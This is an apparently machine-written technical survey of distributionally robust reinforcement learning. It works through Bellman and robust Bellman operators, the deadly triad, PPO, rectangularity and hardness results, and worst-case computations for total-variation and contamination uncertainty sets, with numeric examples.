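# Robust Bellman operators and distributionally robust reinforcement learning: guarantees, and practice with function approximation

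## Markov decision processes, function approximation and PPO

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Most methods assume that the environment is the same in training and in use. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning instead looks for behaviour that does well in every environment from a set of plausible ones, because a simulator or a batch of data is never an exact copy of the place where the program will run. It uses a robust Bellman operator, which changes one term in an equation that Richard Bellman published in the 1950s. This section covers the ordinary equation first, then the complications that neural networks bring, and then proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that researchers have tried to make robust in several ways.

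### States, values and the Bellman operator

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent (the program that makes the decisions) observes the state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives the reward and moves to a next state $s'$ drawn from $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the textbook problem of balancing a pole on a cart, the state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity and the cart's position and speed, the actions push the cart left or right, and the reward is 1 for every step on which the pole stays up.

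A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all later rewards, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows the policy. Their difference, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, is the advantage of the action.

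The Bellman operator takes any guess at the value function and returns a new one. In the notation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified, it is

$$(T^\pi V)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The true value function $V^\pi$ is the one that this operator leaves unchanged. Repeated application finds it from any starting point, and the reason is short. Apply the operator to two guesses $V$ and $U$ and subtract the results. The rewards cancel, and what remains is $\gamma$ times an average of $V(s')-U(s')$. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so

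$$\max_s|(T^\pi V)(s)-(T^\pi U)(s)|\le\gamma\,\max_s|V(s)-U(s)|.$$

An operator with this property is a contraction. Setting $U=V^\pi$, which is a fixed point, shows that each application multiplies the largest error of $V$ by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an initial error of 100 falls below 1 after at most 459 applications. The fixed point is unique, because the operator would have to bring two distinct fixed points closer together while leaving both unchanged.

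To find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one, we replace the average over actions with a maximum. The bound still holds, because the maxima of two lists differ by at most the largest difference between matching entries. Repeating this update is called value iteration. The agent then takes, in each state, the action with the highest reward plus discounted next value.

### When the simulator is wrong

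The whole calculation assumes that $P$ is known. In practice $P$ comes from a simulator or from data, and this best single guess at the real environment is called the nominal model. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) lists many ways a robot simulator differs from the robot. Simulators usually treat flexible links as rigid, simplify friction and contact, and leave out the battery. A real battery's voltage drops under load, so the motors deliver less torque than in simulation. Masses and friction coefficients are hard to measure and change with wear.

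A recent benchmark shows how much one such parameter, mass, can matter. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares the same robot policies in simulation and on hardware, and every policy succeeds more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One of them, GR00T N1.7, put a single object into a bin in nine of nine simulated episodes but only three of nine real ones. The paper attributes the low real success rates on the bin tasks largely to mass. The real plastic bin is far lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocks it out of place. The ranking of the policies carried over to the hardware, so the simulator was still useful for choosing among them.

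Optimising against a simulator can widen the gap because it favours policies that gain simulated return from errors in the model. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can score well in simulation simply by exploiting such errors.

Suppose a robot can take a fast route or a slow one. The slow route always earns 5. The fast route earns 10 if the robot stays upright and $-20$ if it falls. In the simulator, the robot stays upright with probability 0.9, so the fast route has an expected return of $0.9\cdot10-0.1\cdot20=7$ and the optimal policy takes it. If the real probability is 0.75, the expected return falls to 2.5 and the slow route is better, so the simulator's optimal policy is wrong even though the optimisation was correct.

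The robust answer is to fix a collection of models that could plausibly be true, the uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, and to choose the policy whose worst result over that set is best:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\;J_P(\pi),$$

where $J_P(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ when the transition probabilities are $P$. This is the max-min objective. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a game between the agent and an opponent by the name of "nature", who picks the transition probabilities from the set so as to make the agent's reward as small as possible. In the example, let the chance of staying upright lie anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95. The fast route's worst case is 2.5, so the max-min policy goes slowly. It pays for that caution whenever the simulator was right after all: it earns 5 where 7 was available.

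Averaging over models can lead to a different choice. If every chance between 0.75 and 0.95 is equally likely, the fast route is worth 5.5 on average and is again the better choice. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters at random during training, usually optimises an average of this kind. Averaging requires an assumption about how likely each model is, whereas the max-min objective requires only the set of models. The weakness of the max-min objective is that its result depends on which models the designer includes, and a very wide set can make every risky action look bad.

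Aljalbout and colleagues formulate the goal of transfer differently, as minimizing the absolute difference between simulated and real return. Taken literally, this criterion can be met by a policy that fails equally badly in both settings. The max-min objective avoids this problem because it maximizes the return under the worst model, regardless of how far apart the returns are.

### Similar names for different problems

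The word "distributionally" comes from optimisation under uncertainty. Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three problems. In the first, an adversary picks the worst parameter from a set. In the second, the parameter is random with a known distribution. In the third, called distributionally robust optimisation, the adversary picks the worst distribution from a set of distributions. Transition probabilities are distributions over the next state, so a set of transition models is a set of distributions, and the max-min objective above is distributionally robust in this sense.

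Unlike distributionally robust reinforcement learning, distributional reinforcement learning normally involves a single model. Its methods, such as C51 and quantile regression, learn the whole distribution of returns, whereas an ordinary value function stores only the mean. For the fast route in the simulator, a distributional method would learn that the return is 10 with probability 0.9 and $-20$ otherwise, but not what happens if the 0.9 is wrong. The two fields are related through risk aversion. A cautious agent can use the distribution of returns to give extra weight to bad outcomes, and Moos and colleagues point to proofs that certain risk-averse objectives are equivalent to a worst case over transition models.

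Robustness to perturbed observations concerns cases where the environment follows the nominal model but noise or an attacker alters the policy's input. A neural network may respond to a tiny change in its input with a very different action. A policy can be safe against such changes and still fail when a floor is more slippery than the simulator's, or the reverse. Moos and colleagues treat disturbing forces on the system and corrupted actions as separate categories. Papers on all of these use the phrase "robust reinforcement learning", but a result about one kind of robustness is not evidence about another.

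### Function approximation and temporal-difference learning

Value iteration stores one number per state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trained a simulated two-legged robot whose state has 33 dimensions. A table with only ten levels per dimension would need $10^{33}$ entries. They instead used function approximation, with a neural network of a little over ten thousand parameters. A formula $V_w(s)$ with adjustable weights $w$ replaces the table, and an update at one state also changes the values of others.

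Learning from experience also has to do without the exact average over next states. Temporal-difference learning uses one observed transition at a time. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it computes the error $\delta=r+\gamma V_w(s')-V_w(s)$ and moves the weights a little way to reduce it:

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,\delta\,\nabla_w V_w(s),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The target $r+\gamma V_w(s')$ contains the current estimate of the next state's value, a practice that researchers call bootstrapping. The alternative is to wait for the end of the episode and use the actual return, which avoids this circularity but is much noisier. With a table, temporal-difference learning converges to the right values under suitable conditions. With function approximation the update is not the gradient of any fixed error, because it treats the target as a constant although the target moves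 with $w$.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses a two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy to show how value estimates can diverge under function approximation. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The approximation has a single weight, with $V(s_1)=w$ and $V(s_2)=2w$, and $s_1$ leads to $s_2$. An update at $s_1$ changes $w$ in proportion to $\gamma\cdot2w-w=(2\gamma-1)w$. For any $\gamma$ above one half, this pushes $w$ away from zero, because raising the estimate at $s_1$ raises the estimate at $s_2$ by twice as much. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a step size of 0.1, a weight of 1 grows to more than 11,000 after a hundred such updates.

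Updates at $s_2$ change the weight in the opposite direction. If $s_2$ leads back to itself, as in the two-state example of *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), each update there changes $w$ in proportion to $-4(1-\gamma)w$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this is $-0.04w$, compared with $0.98w$ for an update at $s_1$, so the weight shrinks only if $s_2$ receives about 25 updates for each one at $s_1$. An agent that learns from its own continuing experience easily meets that condition, since it passes through $s_1$ once and then stays in $s_2$. Off-policy data, which do not come from the policy under evaluation, can have a different mix of states that fails to meet it.

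Murphy explains that the contraction that holds for tables may fail once an approximation $V_w$ with weights $w$ replaces the table. Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. In Baird's counterexample, which has seven states, eight weights and zero rewards, the weights grow without limit even though setting them all to zero would be exactly right. Convergence is guaranteed with a linear approximation and on-policy data.

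Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often this happens with neural networks by running 336 configurations of deep Q-learning, which has all three ingredients, on 57 Atari games with three repetitions each. They limited rewards to the range from $-1$ to 1 and set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. The estimates exceeded 100 in 61% of the runs with the plain Q-learning target. They often climbed above a million before coming back down, but in no run did they grow without bound. Unrealistic estimates tended to accompany poor scores.

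Less bootstrapping helped considerably. With plain Q-learning, 94% of runs passed the limit when the target used one observed reward before the bootstrap, and 21% did when it used ten. Computing targets from a separate, slowly updated copy of the network also helped, but replaying surprising transitions more often, which makes the data more off-policy, hurt. Each run covered only about 20 million frames, so the results are better evidence about early training than late training. Murphy also describes a more recent proof that temporal-difference learning with a sufficiently wide neural network converges even off-policy, if the design keeps the network's normalised features and its final weights bounded. These findings are for ordinary targets, and a robust update can diverge in an additional way.

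### Proximal policy optimisation

PPO avoids much of this trouble by learning from fresh data. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as an actor-critic method, in which one network, the actor, is the policy and another, the critic, estimates the policy's value function. Training repeats the following cycle.

**Collecting rollouts.** The algorithm runs several copies of the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in the environment, each for a fixed number of steps, and records the states, actions and rewards. It optimises on this batch for a few passes and then discards it.

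**Fitting the critic.** Training minimises the squared difference between the critic's value $V(s_t)$ and a target computed from the batch. The target can be the observed discounted return or a blend of observed rewards and earlier value estimates. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues saw no difference in performance between the two in their 2015 experiments.

**Computing advantages.** For each action the algorithm asks how much better things went than the critic expected. The one-step answer is the temporal-difference error $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. Looking $k$ steps ahead gives another estimate, which uses $k$ real rewards before it falls back on the critic. Generalised advantage estimation takes an average of all these estimates with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each extra step, and the sum collapses to

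$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},$$

which PPO cuts off at the end of the rollout. At $\lambda=0$ the estimate is $\delta_t$ alone: low in noise, but biased whenever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda=1$ it is the full observed return minus $V(s_t)$, and errors in the critic no longer bias the policy update, though the noise of every later reward enters. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, an error 50 steps later has a weight of about 5%, against 61% at $\lambda=1$. Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 and found the bias at $\lambda=0$ prohibitive.

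PPO should compute the advantages before fitting the critic to the current batch. If the critic fitted that batch perfectly first, every $\delta_t$ could be zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

**Taking a clipped policy step.** Let $\rho_t(\theta)=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ be the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. PPO maximises the batch average of

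$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

typically with $\epsilon=0.2$. If an action had an advantage of 2, raising its probability by 20% lifts the term from 2 to 2.4, and any further increase adds nothing. If the advantage was $-2$ and the ratio has drifted up to 1.5, the minimum keeps the full penalty of $-3$, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down. The clip removes the incentive to move far from the old policy without strictly forbidding it. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\epsilon=0.2$ and $-0.39$ without any clipping or penalty.

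Language-model training uses the same objective, with the next piece of text as the action. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) states the objective in this form, as the baseline it aims to replace.

The PPO paper calls the clipped objective a "pessimistic bound" and lists robustness among its aims. "Pessimistic" describes the estimate of how much a policy change will gain on the current batch, and "robust" means that the algorithm works on many problems without retuning. Neither word refers to an uncertain environment. The rollouts come from the nominal model, so the critic's targets and the advantages also describe that model. Standard PPO can therefore learn the fast route in the earlier example, as value iteration does.

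## The robust Bellman operator and its guarantees

A direct attack on the max-min objective would test every policy against every model in the uncertainty set, which is hopeless for all but tiny problems. The robust Bellman operator takes the worst case one step at a time instead. For each state $s$ and action $a$, let $\mathcal U(s,a)$ be the set of next-state distributions that the designer considers plausible. The operator replaces the expected next value with the lowest expected value over that set:

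$$(\mathcal T V)(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{p\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

The infimum is a minimum whenever the set is closed. To evaluate a fixed policy $\pi$, we replace the maximum with an average over $\pi(a\mid s)$ and write $\mathcal T^\pi$. If every set contains only the nominal distribution, both operators reduce to the ordinary Bellman operators. Otherwise the worst distribution depends on $V$, because it shifts probability towards the next states with the lowest values under $V$.

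Satia and Lave studied decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities as early as 1973, but the modern theory goes back to two journal papers of 2005, *Robust dynamic programming*, which began as a technical report (Iyengar, 2002), and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). The recursion is easy to write down, but, as Iyengar stressed, it is harder to prove that its solution is the max-min value. This requires the uncertainty set to be rectangular: nature's choice of transition probabilities at one state and action must not restrict its choices anywhere else. We first assume rectangularity, then consider what happens without it.

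### Why repeated updates converge

The proof uses two properties of $\mathcal T$. The first is monotonicity, which means that if $V\le W$ in every state, then $\mathcal TV\le\mathcal TW$. This holds because the expected value of $V$ under any distribution is at most that of $W$, and taking the minimum over distributions and then the maximum over actions preserves this order. The second is that adding a constant $c$ to $V$ in every state adds $\gamma c$ to $\mathcal TV$, because the probabilities in each distribution sum to one.

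Now let $c=\max_s|V(s)-W(s)|$. Then $W-c\le V\le W+c$ in every state, and applying the operator to all three gives

$$\mathcal TW-\gamma c\;\le\;\mathcal TV\;\le\;\mathcal TW+\gamma c.$$

The two results therefore differ by at most $\gamma c$ anywhere, so the robust operator is a contraction with the same factor $\gamma$ as the ordinary one. The argument does not require the sets to be small or convex, and it also works for $\mathcal T^\pi$.

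Like the ordinary operator, the robust operator therefore has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates, now called robust value iteration, approach it from any starting guess. In Iyengar's tests on random problems with 500 states, ten actions and $\gamma=0.9$, ordinary value iteration took about 154 sweeps and robust value iteration about 151, but a robust sweep took nearly twice as long because of the minimisation inside it. With 2,000 states, the robust run took almost five times as long. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, had promised robustness at "practically no extra computing cost", but that describes how the computation grows in theory, and the measured overhead was larger.

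As in ordinary value iteration, choosing an action in each state that attains the maximum at the fixed point $V^*$ gives an optimal policy. This policy is stationary, meaning that it applies the same rule at every step, and it needs no memory or randomness. Iyengar proved that no policy does better in the worst case, even one that uses the whole history.

The robust value of a policy, $V^\pi_{\text{rob}}$, is the fixed point of $\mathcal T^\pi$, and it is a lower bound on the policy's return in every model of the set. To see why, pick any model $P$ in the set and let $T^\pi_P$ be the ordinary operator for that model. An expected value under $P$ is never below the minimum over the set, so

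$$V^\pi_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal T^\pi V^\pi_{\text{rob}}\le T^\pi_P V^\pi_{\text{rob}}.$$

Since $T^\pi_P$ is also monotone, applying it repeatedly to both sides preserves the inequality, and the right-hand side converges to the true value of $\pi$ under $P$. The same argument works if the model changes between time steps, provided that it stays inside the set, so the guarantee also covers a drifting environment, such as a robot whose joints wear. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives an optimistic operator and, by the same argument, an upper bound.

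### A machine that can break

Consider a machine that either works or is broken. A broken machine earns no further reward, so its value is 0. A working machine can run fast or slow. Running fast gives a reward of 2 per step and keeps the machine working with probability 0.9, an estimate that may be off by up to 0.1. Running slow gives a reward of 1.1 per step and keeps the machine working with probability 0.99, an estimate that may be off by up to 0.01. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. If a mode gives reward $r$ per step and keeps the machine working with probability $p$, the value $v$ of always using that mode satisfies $v=r+0.9\,p\,v$, so $v=r/(1-0.9p)$.

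| Mode | Pay | Survival probability | Nominal value | Robust value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 0.9 (0.8 to 1) | 10.53 | 7.14 | 20 |
| Slow | 1.1 | 0.99 (0.98 to 1) | 10.09 | 9.32 | 11 |

Fast running has the higher value under the nominal model, but slow running has the higher robust value. Switching to slow running lowers the return by about 4% if the nominal model is right and raises it by about 30% in the worst case. A margin smaller than 0.1 is enough to justify the switch, because slow running has the better worst case once the survival probability of fast running could be as low as 0.873.

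Starting from zero, robust value iteration selects fast running in each of its first five sweeps, which give the working machine values of 2, 3.44, 4.48, 5.22 and 5.76. The two modes are equally good when a working machine is worth about 5.56 at the next step. The fifth value exceeds this threshold, so the sixth sweep selects slow running. Early sweeps are equivalent to planning for a machine with only a few steps left, for which the higher reward from fast running matters more than the risk of a breakdown.

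### When the errors are coupled

The term "rectangularity" comes from work in economics by Epstein and Schneider. If we plot the machine's probability of surviving fast running against its probability of surviving slow running, the uncertainty set is a rectangle, because any value on one axis can go with any value on the other. In general, a set is rectangular by state and action if it is the product of the separate sets $\mathcal U(s,a)$. If the probabilities are linked, for instance because both depend on the quality of the same steel, the set covers only part of the rectangle.

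Iyengar uses an urn to show how a link can break the recursion. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, with between 15 and 45 blue. Someone draws a ball and reveals first whether it is green, and later its colour. A bet that pays 1 if the ball is red is worth exactly 1/3, because 30 of the 90 balls are red whatever the mix of the others.

The robust recursion works backwards. Given that the ball is not green, the worst urn for the bet is the one with 45 blue balls, where red has a chance of $30/75=0.4$. One step earlier, the worst urn is the one with only 15 blue balls, where the chance of passing the "not green" test is $45/90=0.5$. The recursion multiplies these chances and values the bet at 0.2. No single urn gives this value, since the recursion uses a different urn at each step. The result is a valid lower bound, but not the worst case over the models the designer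 had in mind.

Shapiro (2014) defines a set as rectangular if the worst case over the whole problem decomposes into a chain of worst cases, one per stage. Some linked sets give the same answer as the full rectangle. For example, if poor steel lowers the survival probability of both modes, the worst steel for one mode is also the worst for the other, and the machine's robust values stay at 7.14 and 9.32. The answers can differ when the worst cases for different states or actions require different values of the shared quantity.

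A weaker condition, rectangularity by state, lets the transition distributions of actions in the same state depend on each other, but not those in different states. Nature then chooses the distributions for all actions of a state together, without seeing which action the agent has drawn. An example from Suilen and colleagues reduces to two next states worth 50 and 100. Action $a$ leads to the poor state with probability $x$, and action $b$ leads to the good state with the same probability $x$, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If the policy always takes $a$, nature sets $x=0.9$, and if it always takes $b$, nature sets $x=0.1$. The expected value is 55 in both cases. A policy that tosses a fair coin gets 75 whatever $x$ is. The best policy therefore has to randomise, which is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process.

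The robust operator for such sets maximises over probability distributions on actions, and nature minimises over the joint set for the state. The same contraction proof applies, although each update is harder to solve. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 which policies suffice in each case and how hard it is to compute a given policy's worst-case value. For convex sets, Suilen and colleagues summarise the results as follows.

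| Nature chooses | Policies that suffice | Evaluating a given policy |
|---|---|---|
| separately for each state and action | stationary, deterministic | polynomial time |
| separately for each state, jointly over its actions | stationary, randomised | polynomial time |
| jointly across states | history-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |

### How hard the general problem is

A problem is "NP-hard" if a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, prove that the problem is NP-hard for coupled sets by a reduction from Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause of a formula. A similar construction shows what makes the problem hard.

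A process draws a clause at random from a Boolean formula and checks its terms one by one. At a term that contains the variable $x$, the process stops with reward 0 with probability $q_x$, or with probability $1-q_x$ if the term is "not $x$". Otherwise it moves on, and if it gets past the last term the reward is 1. The agent has no decisions to make. Nature sets each $q_x$ between 0 and 1 to minimize the expected reward, which can be zero only if every clause contains a term that stops the process with certainty. This is possible exactly when the formula can be satisfied, so finding the worst model is at least as hard as satisfiability. The difficulty comes from having to use the same $q_x$ everywhere $x$ appears. If nature could choose it afresh each time, it could always make the expected reward zero, and the problem would be trivial.

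Even small coupled sets are hard to plan for. In *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Li (2025) constructs problems with only two transition models in which finding the best deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is NP-hard. If the policy may randomise, the objective has local optima that are not global, so a method that improves the policy in small steps can get stuck. A team with two complete simulators, say one for a dry floor and one for a wet floor, faces this kind of problem. A good policy for such a pair may also need memory, because past slips are evidence about which floor the robot is on. The usual workaround is to enlarge the set until it is rectangular. Nature may then use the wet floor in some states and the dry floor in others, and the robust value can fall below the value in either simulator.

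Rectangular sets are not always computationally easy either. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) studies sets described by linear inequalities. If these sets are rectangular by state and action, a single linear program evaluates a policy in polynomial time. Alternating between evaluating and improving the policy also finds an optimal one in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed.

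No polynomial method is known if the discount factor is part of the input and may be arbitrarily close to 1. Robust value iteration, for example, needs about ten times as many sweeps to shrink an error by a given factor at $\gamma=0.999$ as at $\gamma=0.99$. The underlying reason is that a robust problem can encode a two-player game. If $\mathcal U(s,a)$ contains every distribution over some group of next states, nature in effect chooses the next state, like an opponent making a move. Suilen and Pérez use this to show that a polynomial method would also solve parity games in polynomial time, which researchers have long tried to do. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out that turn-based games with chance moves can already be encoded using a simple family of sets that limit how far each transition probability may move.

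### Factor models

Some coupled sets keep the Bellman recursion. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, build every transition distribution as a mixture of a few shared distributions, or factors:

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i(s,a)\,w_i.$$

The mixing weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known, non-negative and sum to one. The factors $w_i$ are uncertain, and nature chooses each from its own set $\mathcal W_i$ without regard to the others. The paper's example is a patient whose health changes over time. Genetics and physiology affect the transitions between many health states, so an error in one estimated transition should come with related errors in others.

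The recursion survives because nature has the same interest in a factor wherever it appears. Its contribution to the next value is $u_i(s,a)$ times the expected value of $V$ under $w_i$. Since the weight is never negative, the $w_i$ with the lowest expected value is the worst choice for all states and actions together. The robust operator becomes

$$(\mathcal TV)(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i(s,a)\min_{w\in\mathcal W_i}\sum_{s'}w(s')V(s')\Big],$$

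and the contraction proof applies again. It needs only $k$ minimisations per sweep, rather than one for every state and action. Goyal and Grand-Clément also prove that some optimal policy is deterministic, and that it makes no difference whether the agent or nature commits first.

In their experiments on two decision problems, the factor-based policy had a better worst case than the policy from a set that is rectangular by state, and it also had a higher reward under the nominal model. However, the method makes a stronger assumption, that the designer knows the mixing weights exactly, and in practice these come from an approximate factorisation of the estimated transition matrix. Any uncertainty set can be written with one factor per state and action, but the factors are then usually linked and the problem is as hard as before. The method helps when a few separate causes drive the errors.

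### Average reward

Discounting suits problems in which early rewards matter more. For a queue or a warehouse that runs for years, the average reward per step is often the more natural goal, and the guarantees above do not carry over directly. Without discounting, adding a constant $c$ to $V$ adds the same $c$ to the updated values, so the distance between two guesses need not shrink. Wang, Velasquez and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, note that the operator is no longer a contraction and may have more than one fixed point. Their Bellman equation has two unknowns, the worst-case average reward $g$ and a function $V$ that ranks states relative to one another:

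$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)-g+\min_{p\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big].$$

Any constant can be added to $V$ without disturbing the equation. This is harmless, because every solution yields an optimal policy.

The result depends on the "unichain" assumption that, under every policy and every model in the set, the process settles into a single recurring group of states. The machine violates this assumption because its set allows a survival probability of exactly 1, at which a working machine runs for ever and a broken one stays broken for ever. The long-run average also helps little in this example, since any lower survival probability makes it zero in both modes.

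Wang and colleagues offer two algorithms under this assumption. One solves the new equation directly, and the other applies the discounted robust operator while raising $\gamma$ with each sweep, through 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. To justify the second, they show that $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted value converges to the average reward uniformly over all models. Convergence for each model separately would not be enough, because the worst model can change as $\gamma$ grows. They also prove that once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, any optimal policy for the discounted robust problem is also optimal for the average reward. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* instead converts robust problems into two-player games, an approach that also covers average reward.

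### Limits of the guarantee and the charge of conservatism

The lower bound is guaranteed only for models inside the set. The robust value of running the machine slowly is 9.32, which assumes a survival probability of at least 0.98. If the true probability is 0.95, the actual return is 7.59, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the shortfall. Iyengar proposes building the sets from data as confidence regions, which gives the bound a known chance of error. The bound for the whole problem requires every set to contain the truth. If each set separately has a 95% chance of doing so, about 50 of the sets for 1,000 state-action pairs will miss it.

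The opposite complaint is that rectangular sets make nature too powerful. The robust value is calculated as if the estimation errors at 1,000 separate state-action pairs all took their worst values at once, which will practically never happen. Nature may also choose a new distribution each time the agent returns to a state, even if the real probabilities never change. Iyengar proved that, for stationary policies, the worst fixed model is as bad as the worst changing one. This theorem covers repeated visits to the same state and action but not links between different states, so it doesn't support his conclusion that the problems with rectangularity disappear for such policies. In the urn example, the only policy is to wait for the colour, and the recursion still gives 0.2 instead of the correct 1/3.

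The robust policy also loses performance by ignoring experience. If the model is fixed but unknown, an agent could learn from its own transitions and become less cautious, but the robust policy acts the same on the thousandth visit to a state as on the first. Whether this matters depends on how quickly the environment changes. Iyengar contrasts a road network, where delays may well have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, with a data network, where packets return much faster than conditions change. An adversary that can change the model between visits is therefore a reasonable assumption for the road network but too pessimistic for the data network.

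Iyengar compared robust and ordinary optimal policies on randomly generated stopping problems with 100 or 200 states, in which the decision maker either stops and collects a reward or pays to continue. With uncertainty sets at 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy on the estimated model, but its worst-case value was more than two and a half times as high. The two policies chose differently in only a few states, which explains why the gain could be so much larger than the loss. These results come from three simulation runs, and the worst case was taken over the same rectangular sets used to compute the robust policy. They therefore show that robustness can sacrifice little performance on the estimated model, but not how much it gains in a real environment.

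Much of the excess caution comes from the shape and size of the uncertainty set, which the designer can change. A smaller radius gives up some protection for a higher nominal return. Under rectangularity by state, nature cannot react to the chosen action, and factor models remove combinations of errors that no common cause could produce. Ou and Bi describe another option, introduced by Xu and Mannor in 2012, which treats the transition probabilities as random. Nature picks a distribution over models that must agree with known statistics, such as the average of past estimates, so it cannot put all the weight on the single worst model. Ou and Bi reserve the name "distributionally robust" for this version. Under some assumptions, it reduces to a standard robust problem that robust value iteration can solve.

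## Computing the worst case for different uncertainty sets

Each application of the robust Bellman operator needs, for every state and action, the lowest expected next value over the uncertainty set. Designers usually define that set as a ball around the nominal next-state distribution $p^0$. It contains every distribution $p$ whose distance $D(p,p^0)$ from the nominal one is at most a radius $\sigma$, so nature has to solve

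$$\min_p\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(p,p^0)\le\sigma.$$

Computing the worst case directly requires a search over one number per state. For the common distances, the dual problem is a maximisation over a single number and uses only expectations under the nominal distribution. Every trial value of that number gives a lower bound on the worst case, so stopping the search early gives a conservative estimate.

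As a running example, suppose an action leads to a good, middling or bad next state, with values 10, 6 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The nominal mean is 6.8. We give each uncertainty set a radius of 0.1.

### Total variation

The total variation distance is $\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|p(s')-p^0(s')|$, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It lies between 0 and 1. Some papers use the L1 distance, which leaves out the factor of one half, so a total variation radius of 0.1 is an L1 radius of 0.2.

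Nature does best by taking probability from the most valuable states and giving it to the least valuable one. In the example it moves 0.1 from the good state to the bad one, which lowers the expected value by 1, to 5.8. The dual form, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) state it in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, is

$$\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\mathbb E_{p^0}\big[\min(V,\alpha)\big]-\sigma\big(\alpha-\min_{s'}V(s')\big)\Big\},$$

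where $\alpha$ lies between the lowest and the highest value. The number $\alpha$ caps the values. Raising it increases the first term at a rate equal to the probability that $V$ exceeds $\alpha$, and increases the penalty at the rate $\sigma$. The cap should therefore rise until $V$ exceeds it with a probability of no more than $\sigma$. The good state alone has probability 0.5, so the best cap is 10 and the result is $6.8-0.1\cdot10=5.8$.

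The minimum in the penalty is taken over all states, including those with zero probability under the nominal model. For example, if there is a fourth state with value $-50$ and nominal probability zero, nature can move its 0.1 of probability there, which lowers the worst-case value to 0.8.

### Contamination

A contamination set contains all mixtures $(1-\sigma)p^0+\sigma q$, where $q$ is any distribution. With probability $\sigma$, nature picks the next state, and otherwise the nominal model does. No search is necessary, because nature always picks the state with the lowest value:

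$$(1-\sigma)\,\mathbb E_{p^0}[V]+\sigma\min_{s'}V(s').$$

The example gives $0.9\cdot6.8=6.12$. Contamination is milder than total variation because nature replaces a random tenth of the outcomes rather than the best tenth. Every contaminated distribution lies inside the total variation ball of the same radius. Like total variation, contamination can put probability on states outside the nominal model, so including the state worth $-50$ would lower the result to 1.12.

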